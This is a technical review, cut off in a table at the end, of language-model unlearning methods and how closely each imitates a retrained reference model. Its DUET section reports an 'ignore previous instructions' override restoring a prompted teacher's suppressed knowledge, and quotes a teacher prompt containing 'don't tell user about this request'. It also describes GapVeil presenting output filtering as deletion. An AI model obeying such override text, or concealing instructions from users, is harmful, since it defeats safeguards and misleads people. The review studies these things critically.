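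### Proving a deletion without revealing it

If an unlearned model looks like one that was never trained on a person's data, the model alone gives her no evidence that the deletion she asked for took place. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that the provider owes her such evidence. They call this property auditability and want it without leakage, meaning without outsiders being able to tell which data the provider deleted. The two requirements seem to conflict, because others might find a trace that proves deletion. Tiwary and colleagues get around this by giving the provider access to both the original and the unlearned model, while outsiders see only the answers.

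Their audit statistic compares how likely the two models consider a given answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, it is

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unl}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

If the original model gives the right answer about Montenegro a probability of 0.90 per token and the unlearned model gives it 0.20, then $G=\ln(0.90/0.20)\approx1.5$. For a question about an author in the retain set, the two probabilities should be nearly the same, so $G$ should be close to zero. Auditability is the AUC with which $G$ separates the forget set from the retain set, so it is 1 if every forget-set answer has a larger $G$ than every retain-set answer. Comparing with the original model is the right choice here because the provider wants to show that something changed for her data in particular, although the same comparison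 was the weakness of the WMDP experiments.

Some unlearning methods leave little or no gap. For these, Tiwary and colleagues add a second round of training called GapWiden, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\max(0,\,m-G(x,y))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(g_t)\Big].$$

The first term raises the gap on each forget-set answer to a margin $m = 6$. The second term applies a penalty $h$ that grows as $g_t$, the gap at token $t$, moves away from zero, so the model keeps its original probabilities on the retain set.

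A margin of 6 is very large, since it makes the average token in the right answer about 400 times less likely. A probability of 0.90 falls to about 0.002. The reference model in the truth-ratio example gave the same answer a probability of 0.60 per token, a gap of only 0.4. GapWiden therefore moves the model much further from the original than retraining would, and anyone who could see its token probabilities would notice. The large margin also makes the audit easier to pass but no more convincing, because a large gap shows that the provider trained the model to assign her data low probability, not that the model has lost what it learned from it. She would also have to trust the provider's figures, since she can't compute $G$ herself.

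### Drafting with the original model

The second stage, GapVeil, hides the gap from users. It works while the system is answering:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes $G$ for the draft. A large value means that the original model finds the draft likely and the unlearned model doesn't, which suggests that it contains deleted content.
3. If $G$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, the user gets the draft.
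4. Otherwise the system bans the content words of the draft and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the user gets the draft with the smallest gap.

Ignoring the ban and the limit on attempts, users see answers from the distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[G(x,y)\le\tau]}{Z(x)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z(x)$ is the probability that the first draft passes. Take the example in which the original model answers the Montenegro question with historical fiction 98% of the time, romance 1% and a refusal 1%. If the system rejects only historical fiction, then $Z=0.02$ and it would need 50 drafts on average, which is why Tiwary and colleagues ban rejected words. The user then sees romance half the time and a refusal the other half. The reference model in that example mostly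 said romance and hardly ever refused. GapVeil never gives the true answer, which the reference model sometimes guesses, so FADE would be infinite.

The original model writes every answer and the unlearned model only checks the drafts, so the provider has to keep and run the original for as long as the service exists. Tiwary and colleagues describe the deletion as embedded in the unlearned model's parameters, but the model that users talk to still contains all the data. The scheme therefore fails the test that Garg and colleagues set for a whole company. Yoon and colleagues would call the scheme output control, and they object to presenting that as deletion. Tiwary and colleagues say that the scheme suits only models behind an interface that the provider controls, and that using it with downloadable weights would carry severe privacy risks.

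### Results for eleven methods

Tiwary and colleagues applied the scheme to eleven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. No method by itself did well on all four of their criteria. The forget score is the share of new content words in the right answer that the model's reply leaves out. The retain score is the share that the reply includes, measured on retain-set questions. Leakage is scored so that 1 is best. The table gives averages over the eleven methods before and after applying the scheme.

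| Benchmark and model | Forget | Retain | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, largest forget set, Llama 3B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 1.00 |
| TOFU, largest forget set, Llama 8B | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| MUSE news, Llama 7B | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.99 |
| MUSE books, Llama 7B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.99 |

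The retain score rises on TOFU because the undamaged original model is answering again. It falls on MUSE news, where the forget and retain sets are about the same size and share many names and phrases, so the system rejects drafts it should have passed. Tiwary and colleagues also made such mistakes more likely by choosing the threshold $\tau$ with 85% of the weight on catching forget-set answers and 15% on passing retain-set ones.

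The auditability scores are slightly inflated. Tiwary and colleagues tried four statistics, based on the log-probability gap, the KL divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and entropy, and reported the best one for each method on the same data. This can raise a score near 0.5 slightly by chance, but it can't account for scores close to 1. The choice of statistic mattered for GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a training loss on the retain set. It scored 1.0 with three of the statistics and 0.0 with entropy. The entropy test is based on the assumption that forgetting makes a model less certain, but GradDiff made it more certain on forget-set answers, as NPO did in the WMDP experiments.

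Tiwary and colleagues test for leakage with an attacker that reads answers to forget-set questions and to similar questions about invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data, and scores each answer for signs of unlearning. They also ran the attack on a retrained model, a control that the WMDP experiments lack. On the largest TOFU forget set, the attack's AUC on the retrained model was consistent with 0.5 at all three model sizes, as it should be.

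The leakage score is one-sided. It is $2(1-\text{AUC})$, capped at 1, so an attack with an AUC of 0.37 gets a perfect 1 even though reversing the attack's predictions would give an AUC of 0.63. Tiwary and colleagues make this point and also report the distance of the AUC from 0.5, which should be zero for a retrained model. Across the methods, this distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 before GapVeil and from 0.11 to 0.15 afterwards. GapVeil greatly reduced the distance for the worst methods, such as GradDiff (from 0.37 to 0.12), but did not improve on plain gradient ascent, which started at 0.10. GapWiden had first raised that method's distance to 0.30, and GapVeil then undid most of the increase.

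The attacker also runs only four checks. Three measure how much an answer resembles a refusal, and the fourth measures repetition. In the sample answers from Tiwary and colleagues, the system calls Nikolai Abilov "Nikon Abilov" and Elvin Mammadov "Elin Mammadov", probably because it had banned parts of their names along with the rejected drafts. Other answers break off, such as one that stops just before giving a book title. A reference model would rarely make either error, and none of the four checks would detect them.

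## Training towards an estimate of the reference model's outputs

Gradient ascent overshoots because it has no target for how far to raise the loss on each example. If a developer knew what the reference model would output, they could use ordinary training to make the original model's outputs match. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model unlearning, defines the ideal result as the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget data. Nobody has that distribution for a large model, but a developer can try to estimate it.

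### Matching the real outputs

Before estimating anything, Georgiev and colleagues checked whether matching works when the targets are real. They trained reference image classifiers and recorded their logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each class, or each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each one and dividing by the total. They then fine-tuned the original classifier to minimise

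$$L(\theta)=\lVert f_x(\theta)-f_x^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, where $f_x(\theta)$ are the model's logits on image $x$ and $f_x^{\text{ref}}$ are the reference model's.

This procedure, oracle matching, brought the classifier close to the reference models (measured by KLoM) with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. A sample from the retain set, equal to about 4% of the training data, was enough, and training for longer rarely worsened the match on any example.

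Linear regression shows why it is so stable. If $\theta_*$ is the reference model and $X$ contains the inputs of all the training examples, then after $t$ steps with step size $\eta$

$$\theta_t-\theta_*=(I-2\eta X^\top X)^t(\theta_{\text{orig}}-\theta_*).$$

Gradient ascent multiplied the gap between two models by a matrix with a plus sign, so the gap grew. Training towards an estimate of the reference model's outputs changes that sign to a minus, so the gap to the reference model shrinks.

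The forget examples have to be part of this training. In a simulation with 400 weights and 100 examples, five of them in the forget set, matching the reference model on the retain set alone made almost no progress. Nearly all of the change that unlearning required was in directions that the retain examples don't affect. When gradient ascent on the forget set was combined with descent on the retain set, the model moved towards the reference model at first and then diverged.

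### Predicting what removal would do

Datamodel matching replaces the real targets with predictions:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the training data.
2. For each image $x$, fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its half, $\hat f_x(S')=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\beta_i(x)$. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ changes the output on $x$. This regression is the datamodel.
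3. Take the original model's output and subtract the forget set's contribution:
$$h(x)=f_x(\theta_{\text{orig}})-\sum_{i\in D_f}\beta_i(x).$$
4. Fine-tune the original model towards $h(x)$, as in oracle matching.

Suppose the forget set consists of two nearly identical photographs, A and B. A model's margin on A is 5 if it trained on at least one of them and 1 if it trained on neither. Among models trained on random halves of the training data, those with A have an average margin of 5 and those without it have an average of 3, because half of them have B. The coefficient for A is therefore 2, and so is the coefficient for B, by the same reasoning. Subtracting both from 5 gives 1, which is the margin of a model trained on neither photograph.

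Using only each example's effect on itself would give 3, which is too high. In their experiments, Georgiev and colleagues found that these self-effects alone worked for forget sets of random images, which have little to do with one another, but not for groups of similar images. The linear formula can also be wrong. If the developer had to remove only A, it would predict a margin of 3, but the margin would stay at 5 because of B.

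On small image classifiers, the predictions closely matched the outputs of real reference models, and models fine-tuned on the predictions came almost as close to retrained models as those fine-tuned on the real outputs. The largest remaining errors were on a minority of retain-set images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reversed the original model's overfitting on those images.

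A provider could also stop at step 3 and serve $h(x)$ directly. It would then have to keep the original model and estimate a new datamodel for every input a user sends.

### The cost for a language model

The main experiments used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough. They also found that TRAK, an approximation that uses about a thousandth of the compute of their regressions, still beat the earlier unlearning methods by a wide margin. They leave this upfront compute out of their comparisons because a developer does this work once and can then handle many deletion requests.

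Even the version that needs less compute would take an enormous amount for a language model. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the pretraining of Llama-2-7B at more than 184,000 GPU-hours. If a run on half the data takes half as long, 1,000 of them take as much compute as 500 full training runs, so a developer would have to process hundreds of batches of requests before the method used less compute than retraining for each batch. Georgiev and colleagues also expect that the datamodels may need recalibrating after many updates.

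The number of outputs is a further problem. The method fits one regression per class for each image, so a CIFAR-10 image requires ten. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single 20-token answer would require two million. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method directly to language models would take a lot of compute, and that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much compute as training the original model.

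*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids the regressions by scoring how strongly a whole answer can be attributed to the forget set. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers with low scores. A low score is a sensible target because a retrained model's answers also score low. For example, when a retrained Llama-2-7B was asked which book by an invented author shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist, it answered "The X-Ray of Shadows", which scored 0.006. But many answers have low scores, and the score doesn't determine which of them a reference model would give or how often.

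### Training a copy further on the books

Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama-2-7B to behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. Training a model without the books was too expensive, but training one further on them was easy. They fine-tuned a copy on the books for three more epochs, which made it more inclined to mention Harry Potter even when the prompt hardly called for it. Tokens that became more likely in the copy are probably ones that the books taught, so they lowered those logits in the original:

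$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{orig}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{copy}}-v_{\text{orig}}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so tokens whose logits fell in the copy keep their original values. The strength $\alpha$ sets how much the other tokens' logits are lowered.

Suppose a sentence about a boy on a train has only two possible next words. The original model's logits are 5 for "Hogwarts" and 4 for "London", and the copy's are 9 and 4. With $\alpha=1$, the corrected logit for "Hogwarts" is $5-(9-5)=1$, and "London" stays at 4. The probability of "Hogwarts" falls from

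$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^4}\approx 73\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^4}\approx 5\%.$$

The 5% depends on the choice of $\alpha$ and need not match the reference model's probability. At strength $\alpha$, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{4\alpha-1})$, which is 27% at $\alpha=0.5$, 0.09% at $\alpha=2$ and about one in 180 million at $\alpha=5$, the value Eldan and Russinovich used. The right strength is about 0.6 if a reference model would output "Hogwarts" 20% of the time, and about 1.4 if it would do so 1% of the time. A developer can produce almost any probability below 73% by choosing $\alpha$, but needs the reference model to know which one is correct.

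The right probability also depends on the reference model's training data. A model trained without the novels but with the reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries would still have learned about Hogwarts, while one trained without any of these would hardly ever produce the word. Eldan and Russinovich describe their target as a model that wasn't trained on the books, but about a third of their forget set is synthetic blog posts, discussions and wiki-like entries about them. They accept that the method may remove more than the books and suggest training the model on the rest again.

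### From logits to training labels

In the Harry Potter method, Eldan and Russinovich keep only the token with the highest corrected logit as the training label, so the exact probability matters less than which token ranks first. In the train example, the label changes from "Hogwarts" to "London" once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25 and stays the same for any larger value. Fine-tuning then pushes the probability of "London" towards 100%, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to 8% after 80 steps and to practically zero after 120, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

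The formula also fails when the original model already gives nearly all its probability to the right words. Llama does this with "Ron" and "Hermione" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", so further training can hardly raise their probability. If the logit of "Ron" is 12 in the original and 12.5 in the copy, a strength of 5 lowers the logit only to 9.5. In a choice between "Ron" and a generic word with a logit of 3, "Ron" would still have a probability of 99.8%.

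Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second source of predictions. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions typical of the books, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They made these replacements in the text, ran the original model on the result, and used its logits in place of $v_{\text{orig}}$ in the formula. They then fine-tuned the model on the books' own text with the labels obtained this way, so that it learns to continue a passage about Harry as if it were about a stranger. In a sentence like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", these labels would otherwise teach the model to introduce Harry as Jon, so they left repeated names out of the loss.

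The last stage took about 150 gradient steps and an hour or two of GPU time. A familiarity score, based on GPT-4's grading of completions for 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points. The logit formula without the replacements had little effect on familiarity. The unlearned model retained some knowledge. For example, it still completed a sentence about the insult for wizards with non-magical parents with "Mudblood". *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) replied that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than reported.

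Familiarity near zero doesn't show that the model resembles one that never read the books. Eldan and Russinovich also tested the method on Phi-1.5, a small model trained on synthetic data, after training it on the books. The same model without the books would have been a natural reference, but they report only that the results were similar to Llama's.

### Correcting the output with two small models

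Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small models, usually with one to three billion parameters. On TOFU, the first, $p$, learns from the forget and retain sets, and the second, $q$, from the retain set only. The difference between them estimates what removing the forget set does to a model's predictions, and Merchant and Levy add it to the logits of the large original model $P$:

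$$\hat\ell_Q=\ell_P+\alpha(\ell_q-\ell_p).$$

In terms of probabilities, the corrected system gives each possible next token $v$ a probability proportional to

$$P(v)\cdot\big(q(v)/p(v)\big)^{\alpha},$$

where all three models have read the same preceding text.

With $\alpha=1$, this estimate would be exact if removing the forget set changed each token's probability by the same factor in the small model as in the large one, up to rescaling. That is a strong assumption, because a large model may memorise the forget set more firmly than a small one, and the difference between the small models would then be too weak a correction.

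The Montenegro question illustrates this. The original and reference probabilities below come from the FADE example, and those for the small models are made up.

| Model | Historical fiction | Romance | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $P$ | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Small model with the forget set, $p$ | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Small model without it, $q$ | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Corrected, $\alpha=1$ | 57.6% | 37.1% | 5.3% |
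| Corrected, $\alpha=1.5$ | 15.7% | 80.0% | 4.3% |
| Corrected, $\alpha=2$ | 2.4% | 95.7% | 2.0% |
| Reference | 14% | 85% | 1% |

A strength of 1 leaves the true answer as the most likely one, and a strength of 2 makes it much too unlikely. In this example 1.5 is about right, but we can tell that only from the last row of the table.

Merchant and Levy also tried a rank-based version, which rules out the $k$ tokens with the largest divergence and leaves the other logits alone.

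Both versions run three models at once. Adding two small models of $n$ parameters each to a large model of $N$ parameters increases compute by a fraction $2n/N$, which is 25% for two 1-billion-parameter models and an 8-billion-parameter one. To avoid this extra compute, Merchant and Levy distil the corrected system into one model. They freeze the system and train a copy of the original model on the forget set to minimise the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the system's.

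By their formula, ten epochs of this training for the 8-billion-parameter model save more compute than they use once users have processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. For a forget set the size of Eldan and Russinovich's, that is about 400 million tokens. Distillation also lets the developer delete the original model and $p$, both of which were trained on the forget set. Without distillation, the provider keeps running the original, as in GapVeil.

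### Comparison with a retrained model

Merchant and Levy compared the methods with a reference model on TOFU's largest forget set, using Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, a higher forgetting score means the model reproduces less of the forget set. The privacy score falls if a model has forgotten too little or too much, and the usefulness score measures performance on everything else. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three.

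| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Harry Potter method | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
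| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The rank-based version has the best combined score, higher than the reference model's. This is a drawback if the goal is indistinguishability, because the rank-based version reproduces far less of the forget set than a model that never saw that data. The linear correction is within 0.03 of the reference model on all three measures. The distilled version is about as close on forgetting but further away on privacy and usefulness. When Merchant and Levy sampled many answers to each question, the distilled version leaked about as much forgotten content as the reference model.

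The Harry Potter method did worse than NPO and RMU, though Merchant and Levy implemented and tuned it themselves. Eldan and Russinovich designed it for novels full of distinctive names and doubted that it would work on other kinds of text.

These results depend on the strength $\alpha$. With the 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the privacy score was 0.53 at $\alpha=1$, 0.95 at 1.5 and 0.73 at 2. Usefulness stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 at every strength, so a developer couldn't have found the right value by checking general ability. With 3-billion-parameter auxiliaries the best strength was about 1.2, which fits the idea that larger auxiliaries need less amplification. On MUSE, where Merchant and Levy trained $p$ only on the forget set, the best values for question answering were 0.8 and 1.0. On TOFU's privacy score with the smaller auxiliaries, only 1.4 and 1.5 had confidence intervals that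 overlapped the reference model's, although Merchant and Levy write that a broad range of settings is statistically indistinguishable from retraining.

The strength of the correction matters in some practical uses. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that tests a model's decisions as if the 2008 financial crisis hadn't happened yet. If forecasters at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an over-corrected model would put it lower, and the test would be misleading. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which also works with logit differences, fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter passages and then made it unlearn them. The resulting model's output overlapped less with the real text than it had before fine-tuning, which the paper counts as effective unlearning. If the model before fine-tuning is the reference, this is a sign of over-correction.

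### What each estimate depends on

| Method | Main assumption | What the developer needs | Closeness to a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodel matching | Effects of training examples roughly add up | Hundreds to thousands of training runs, or an approximation such as TRAK | Close on most individual images, compared with 100 retrained classifiers |
| Harry Potter method | Further training raises the tokens that the books taught, and generic names hide the rest | One further-trained copy and a list of replacements | Far on TOFU, in Merchant and Levy's test |
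| Divergence Decoding | Removing data shifts small and large models alike, up to the strength $\alpha$ | Two small models, one of them without the knowledge | Close on TOFU's average scores, with a tuned $\alpha$ |

Datamodel matching has the best evidence, because Georgiev and colleagues compared distributions over many models, example by example. Its correction also has a natural strength of 1, though they found that scaling it down to about 0.9 helped slightly. The same factor worked for different forget sets, so a developer could calibrate it once on a practice set. But all of this evidence comes from image classifiers.

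Divergence Decoding takes little enough compute to use on language models, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its confidence intervals come from resampling, not from training several reference models, so they don't measure how much two reference models would differ. The unlearned model's average scores can also match the reference model's even when their individual answers differ.

The method also requires that the small model $q$ not know the content to be forgotten. This is easy on TOFU, where the authors are fictional and $q$ never trains on the forgotten ones. But an ordinary small model trained on the same web data would already know something about dangerous viruses, so $q$ and $p$ would differ too little to correct anything. The developer would have to pretrain a small model on data that excludes the topic. Auxiliary models from other families work less well than a matching pair. On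 TOFU, models from OLMo, Gemma and Qwen reached combined scores of at most 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the Llama pair.

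## Training a model to respond fluently without the knowledge

When Divergence Decoding has no suitable small model, other methods can take the target from the original model. Some prompt the original model to behave like someone who lacks the knowledge, and others train it on wrong answers or disrupt the step that produces the right one. These methods aim for *fluent ignorance*, meaning that the model answers questions about the removed content coherently and naturally without including that content.

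Hina Ameen is the correct answer to a TOFU question about the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. A gibberish reply would show ignorance but would not be fluent. "I can't discuss this author" is fluent, but a model has to recognise the author to know that she is off limits. A model that didn't know the answer could fluently give an admission ("I don't know who that is"), a hedged guess ("possibly Anaya Jehangir, but I'm not sure") or a confident invention ("Anaya Jehangir"). Researchers often count both the admission and "I can't discuss this author" as refusals, although an ignorant model would have no reason to say the second.

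### Away from the expert, towards the novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, set three criteria for removing a concept. *Innocence* means that the model has lost the knowledge, *seamlessness* that it still writes fluently when someone asks about the concept, and *specificity* that its other abilities survive. They also test how well the result holds up against attacks. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the original model as a classifier. If a passage is much more likely after "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after a similar sentence about a novice, the model in effect judges it to be expert text. ELM lowers the probability of such text. With $c_-$ for the expert prompt and $c_+$ for the novice prompt, the target is

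$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $P$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. The erasing loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the new model's predictions on texts about the concept. A retain loss does the same on other texts, with the original model's unchanged predictions as the target.

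This is the Divergence Decoding formula with two prompts in place of two small models. Gandikota and colleagues set the strength $\eta$ to 500, whereas Merchant and Levy's best values were between 0.8 and 1.5. The made-up numbers below show the effect on a sentence about how a virus enters a cell.

| Next word | Original | Expert prompt | Novice prompt | Target, $\eta=1$ | Target, $\eta=2$ | Target, $\eta=500$ |
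|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 90% | 95% | 70% | 48.1% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Everyday word | 9% | 4.9% | 28% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Off-topic word | 1% | 0.1% | 2% | 14.5% | 53.9% | 100% |

Taken literally, the formula at 500 puts nearly all the probability on the word with the highest ratio of probability under the novice prompt to probability under the expert prompt, even if the novice would use that word only 2% of the time. This produces an exaggerated opposite of an expert's writing, unlike that of a novice or a model that never read about viruses. It could also explain why a small model trained with only ELM's erasing loss wrote gibberish.

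The target's direction still matters. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random values, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 64.4% to 57.9%, whereas the full method lowered it to 29.7%. They trained on 5,000 biology passages of up to 700 characters and changed only a small set of added weights in layers 4 to 7.

The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 25 in the first two columns. The measure of fluency is the perplexity of the answers to WMDP questions, computed with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so predictable text has a low perplexity.

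| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
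| | ELM, erasing and retain losses only | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

Gandikota and colleagues say that ELM's text is more fluent than RMU's. That is true for Zephyr, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct RMU's perplexity is lower than both ELM's and the original model's. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency, because a phrase repeated over and over is also very predictable. Closeness to the original model's perplexity would be a better sign of seamlessness than the lowest value. ELM did well on innocence and specificity for every model they tried. It also lowered accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the Harry Potter method lowered it to 58.6%.

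### Calling the subject harmful

For the smaller models they added a third loss. They write that the ideal is to mimic a model that was never exposed to the concept in pretraining, but the training step instead appends to each prompt a sentence describing the concept as harmful and proposing a more enjoyable topic. It then generates a continuation with the target distribution and trains the model on that continuation.

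When the resulting Zephyr model was asked what role a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus plays in cancer, it responded with "Ew", a suggestion of something more carefree, and text about computer viruses and video games. The output also raised the question of what "the novice writer" knew, a phrase that seems to have leaked from the training prompt. When the model was asked which pathogen forms abscesses and can relapse after treatment, it produced text about herpes and Alcoholics Anonymous.

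A model that had never read about Epstein–Barr virus would have no reason to express distaste for it. It would probably use what it knew of other viruses to give a sensible but possibly wrong answer. Anyone reading ELM's answers could tell them from that model's without a classifier. Gandikota and colleagues note that ELM's behaviour is configurable, and that the two largest models (with 32 and 70 billion parameters) stayed fluent without the fluency training.

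### A prompted copy as the teacher

A simpler way to get a target that appears not to know the content is to put an instruction before the question. Anyone who can remove or override the instruction gets the knowledge back, so the developer trains a second copy of the model, the student, to answer the same way without the instruction.

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, do this for the first token of the answer only. The teacher is the original model with an instruction, and the student is a copy that sees just the question. For each question $x$, they take the 1,000 tokens with the highest logits under the teacher and minimise

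$$\sum_{i\in \text{top }1000} l\big(g_\theta^{\,i}(x),\;g_{\text{orig}}^{\,i}(\text{instruction}+x)\big),$$

where $g^i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $l$ is a distance between two numbers that limits the effect of outliers. They use the same loss on retain-set questions, because the instruction should hardly alter an answer about something else. Training needs only questions. For Harry Potter, they used 100 forget questions totalling 1,319 tokens, while the books run to about 1.4 million.

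The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, where the first two columns are word overlap with the right answers.

| Model | 500 Harry Potter questions | Retain questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| NPO, KL divergence on retain set | 33.62 | 80.28 | 59.47 |
| Training on written refusals | 37.75 | 75.32 | 60.48 |

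The student suppresses the content almost as well as its teacher, and the suppression is harder to undo. When Zhong and colleagues told both models to ignore previous instructions, the teacher's overlap rose from 4.52 back up to 37.62, while the student's rose only from 5.98 to 7.27.

The student learns from the teacher, so the wording of the teacher's instruction matters. For Harry Potter questions, the instruction tells the teacher to answer "as if you never knew about it", but the student's most likely first words after training include "None" and "Unfortunately". Zhong and colleagues wanted this because they prefer a clear refusal to misinformation. The WMDP instructions ask for refusals without mentioning ignorance. The one for cybersecurity tells the teacher to refuse all security questions with a fixed sentence, and the one for biology tells it to refuse for safety reasons.

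Zhong and colleagues come closest to fluent ignorance in a variant for continuing passages of text, where they instruct the teacher to carry on naturally without any reference to Harry Potter and add "don't tell user about this request". Overlap with the real text fell from 26.48 to 1.58 on Harry Potter passages and rose slightly, from 65.75 to 67.19, on general passages. They don't compare with a model trained without the books, so we can't tell whether 1.58 is lower than such a model would score. It probably is, because some words of any continuation are easy to guess.

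### Teaching along the student's own answers

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also uses an instructed teacher, but supervises whole answers. The student writes an answer, and the training loss at each token is the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and the teacher's. The teacher reads the same partial answer with the instruction in front, except on retain-set questions, where it gets no instruction.

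This runs into a difficulty. Asked where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the instructed teacher refuses. But the student, before it has learned anything, starts with "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", and once those words are on the page the teacher tends to complete the sentence truthfully. So the instruction affects the first token or two and little after that. To measure this, Pang and colleagues take a revealing answer $y$ and compute, at each token,

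$$\Delta_t=\log P(y_t\mid \text{instruction},x,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The *supervision signal* is the average of $-\Delta_t$. A value of 1 means the instruction cuts the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 2.7. They accept a teacher if the signal, averaged over the forget set, exceeds 1 both for the whole answer and for its second half. If it doesn't, they first fine-tune the teacher a little to refuse when given the instruction, using 20 made-up examples for TOFU.

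A weak teacher does more damage under one form of the loss than the other. KL divergence is not symmetric. If the student gives a token the probability $s$ and the teacher gives it $r$, the two possible gradients on the student's logit for that token are

$$s-r\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\left(\ln\frac{s}{r}-K\right).$$

The first belongs to the loss averaged over the teacher's tokens, and the second to the loss averaged over the student's tokens. $K$ is the value of the second loss.

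Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher assigns 99% probability to the one that starts a refusal while the student assigns it 0.01%. The first form's gradient is about −0.99. The second form's is about −0.0014, roughly 700 times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's probability. With the untrained teacher, Llama-2-7B's overlap with the forget-set answers fell to 0.04 under the first form but stayed at 0.74 under the second. With the improved teacher, both reached 0.003.

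Supervising only the first token worked for Zhong and colleagues, but it left overlaps of 0.92 and 0.45 in tests by Pang and colleagues. The two experiments used different losses, models and data, so comparing them doesn't establish how much of an answer needs supervision.

LEAF-OPD never instructs the teacher to answer as an ignorant model would. On TOFU, the teacher must reply "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that question," and on news articles from MUSE it must say something very similar. On RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real celebrities, the instruction states that the knowledge has been removed and allows only "I don't know." This reply is worded as an admission of ignorance, but the teacher still has the knowledge.

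Pang and colleagues also trained reference models on TOFU, where the task was to forget two of the 200 authors. Comparing against them shows how far the unlearned model is from one that never learned the content.

| Model | Version | Forget quality | Overlap with forget-set answers | Overlap with retain-set answers |
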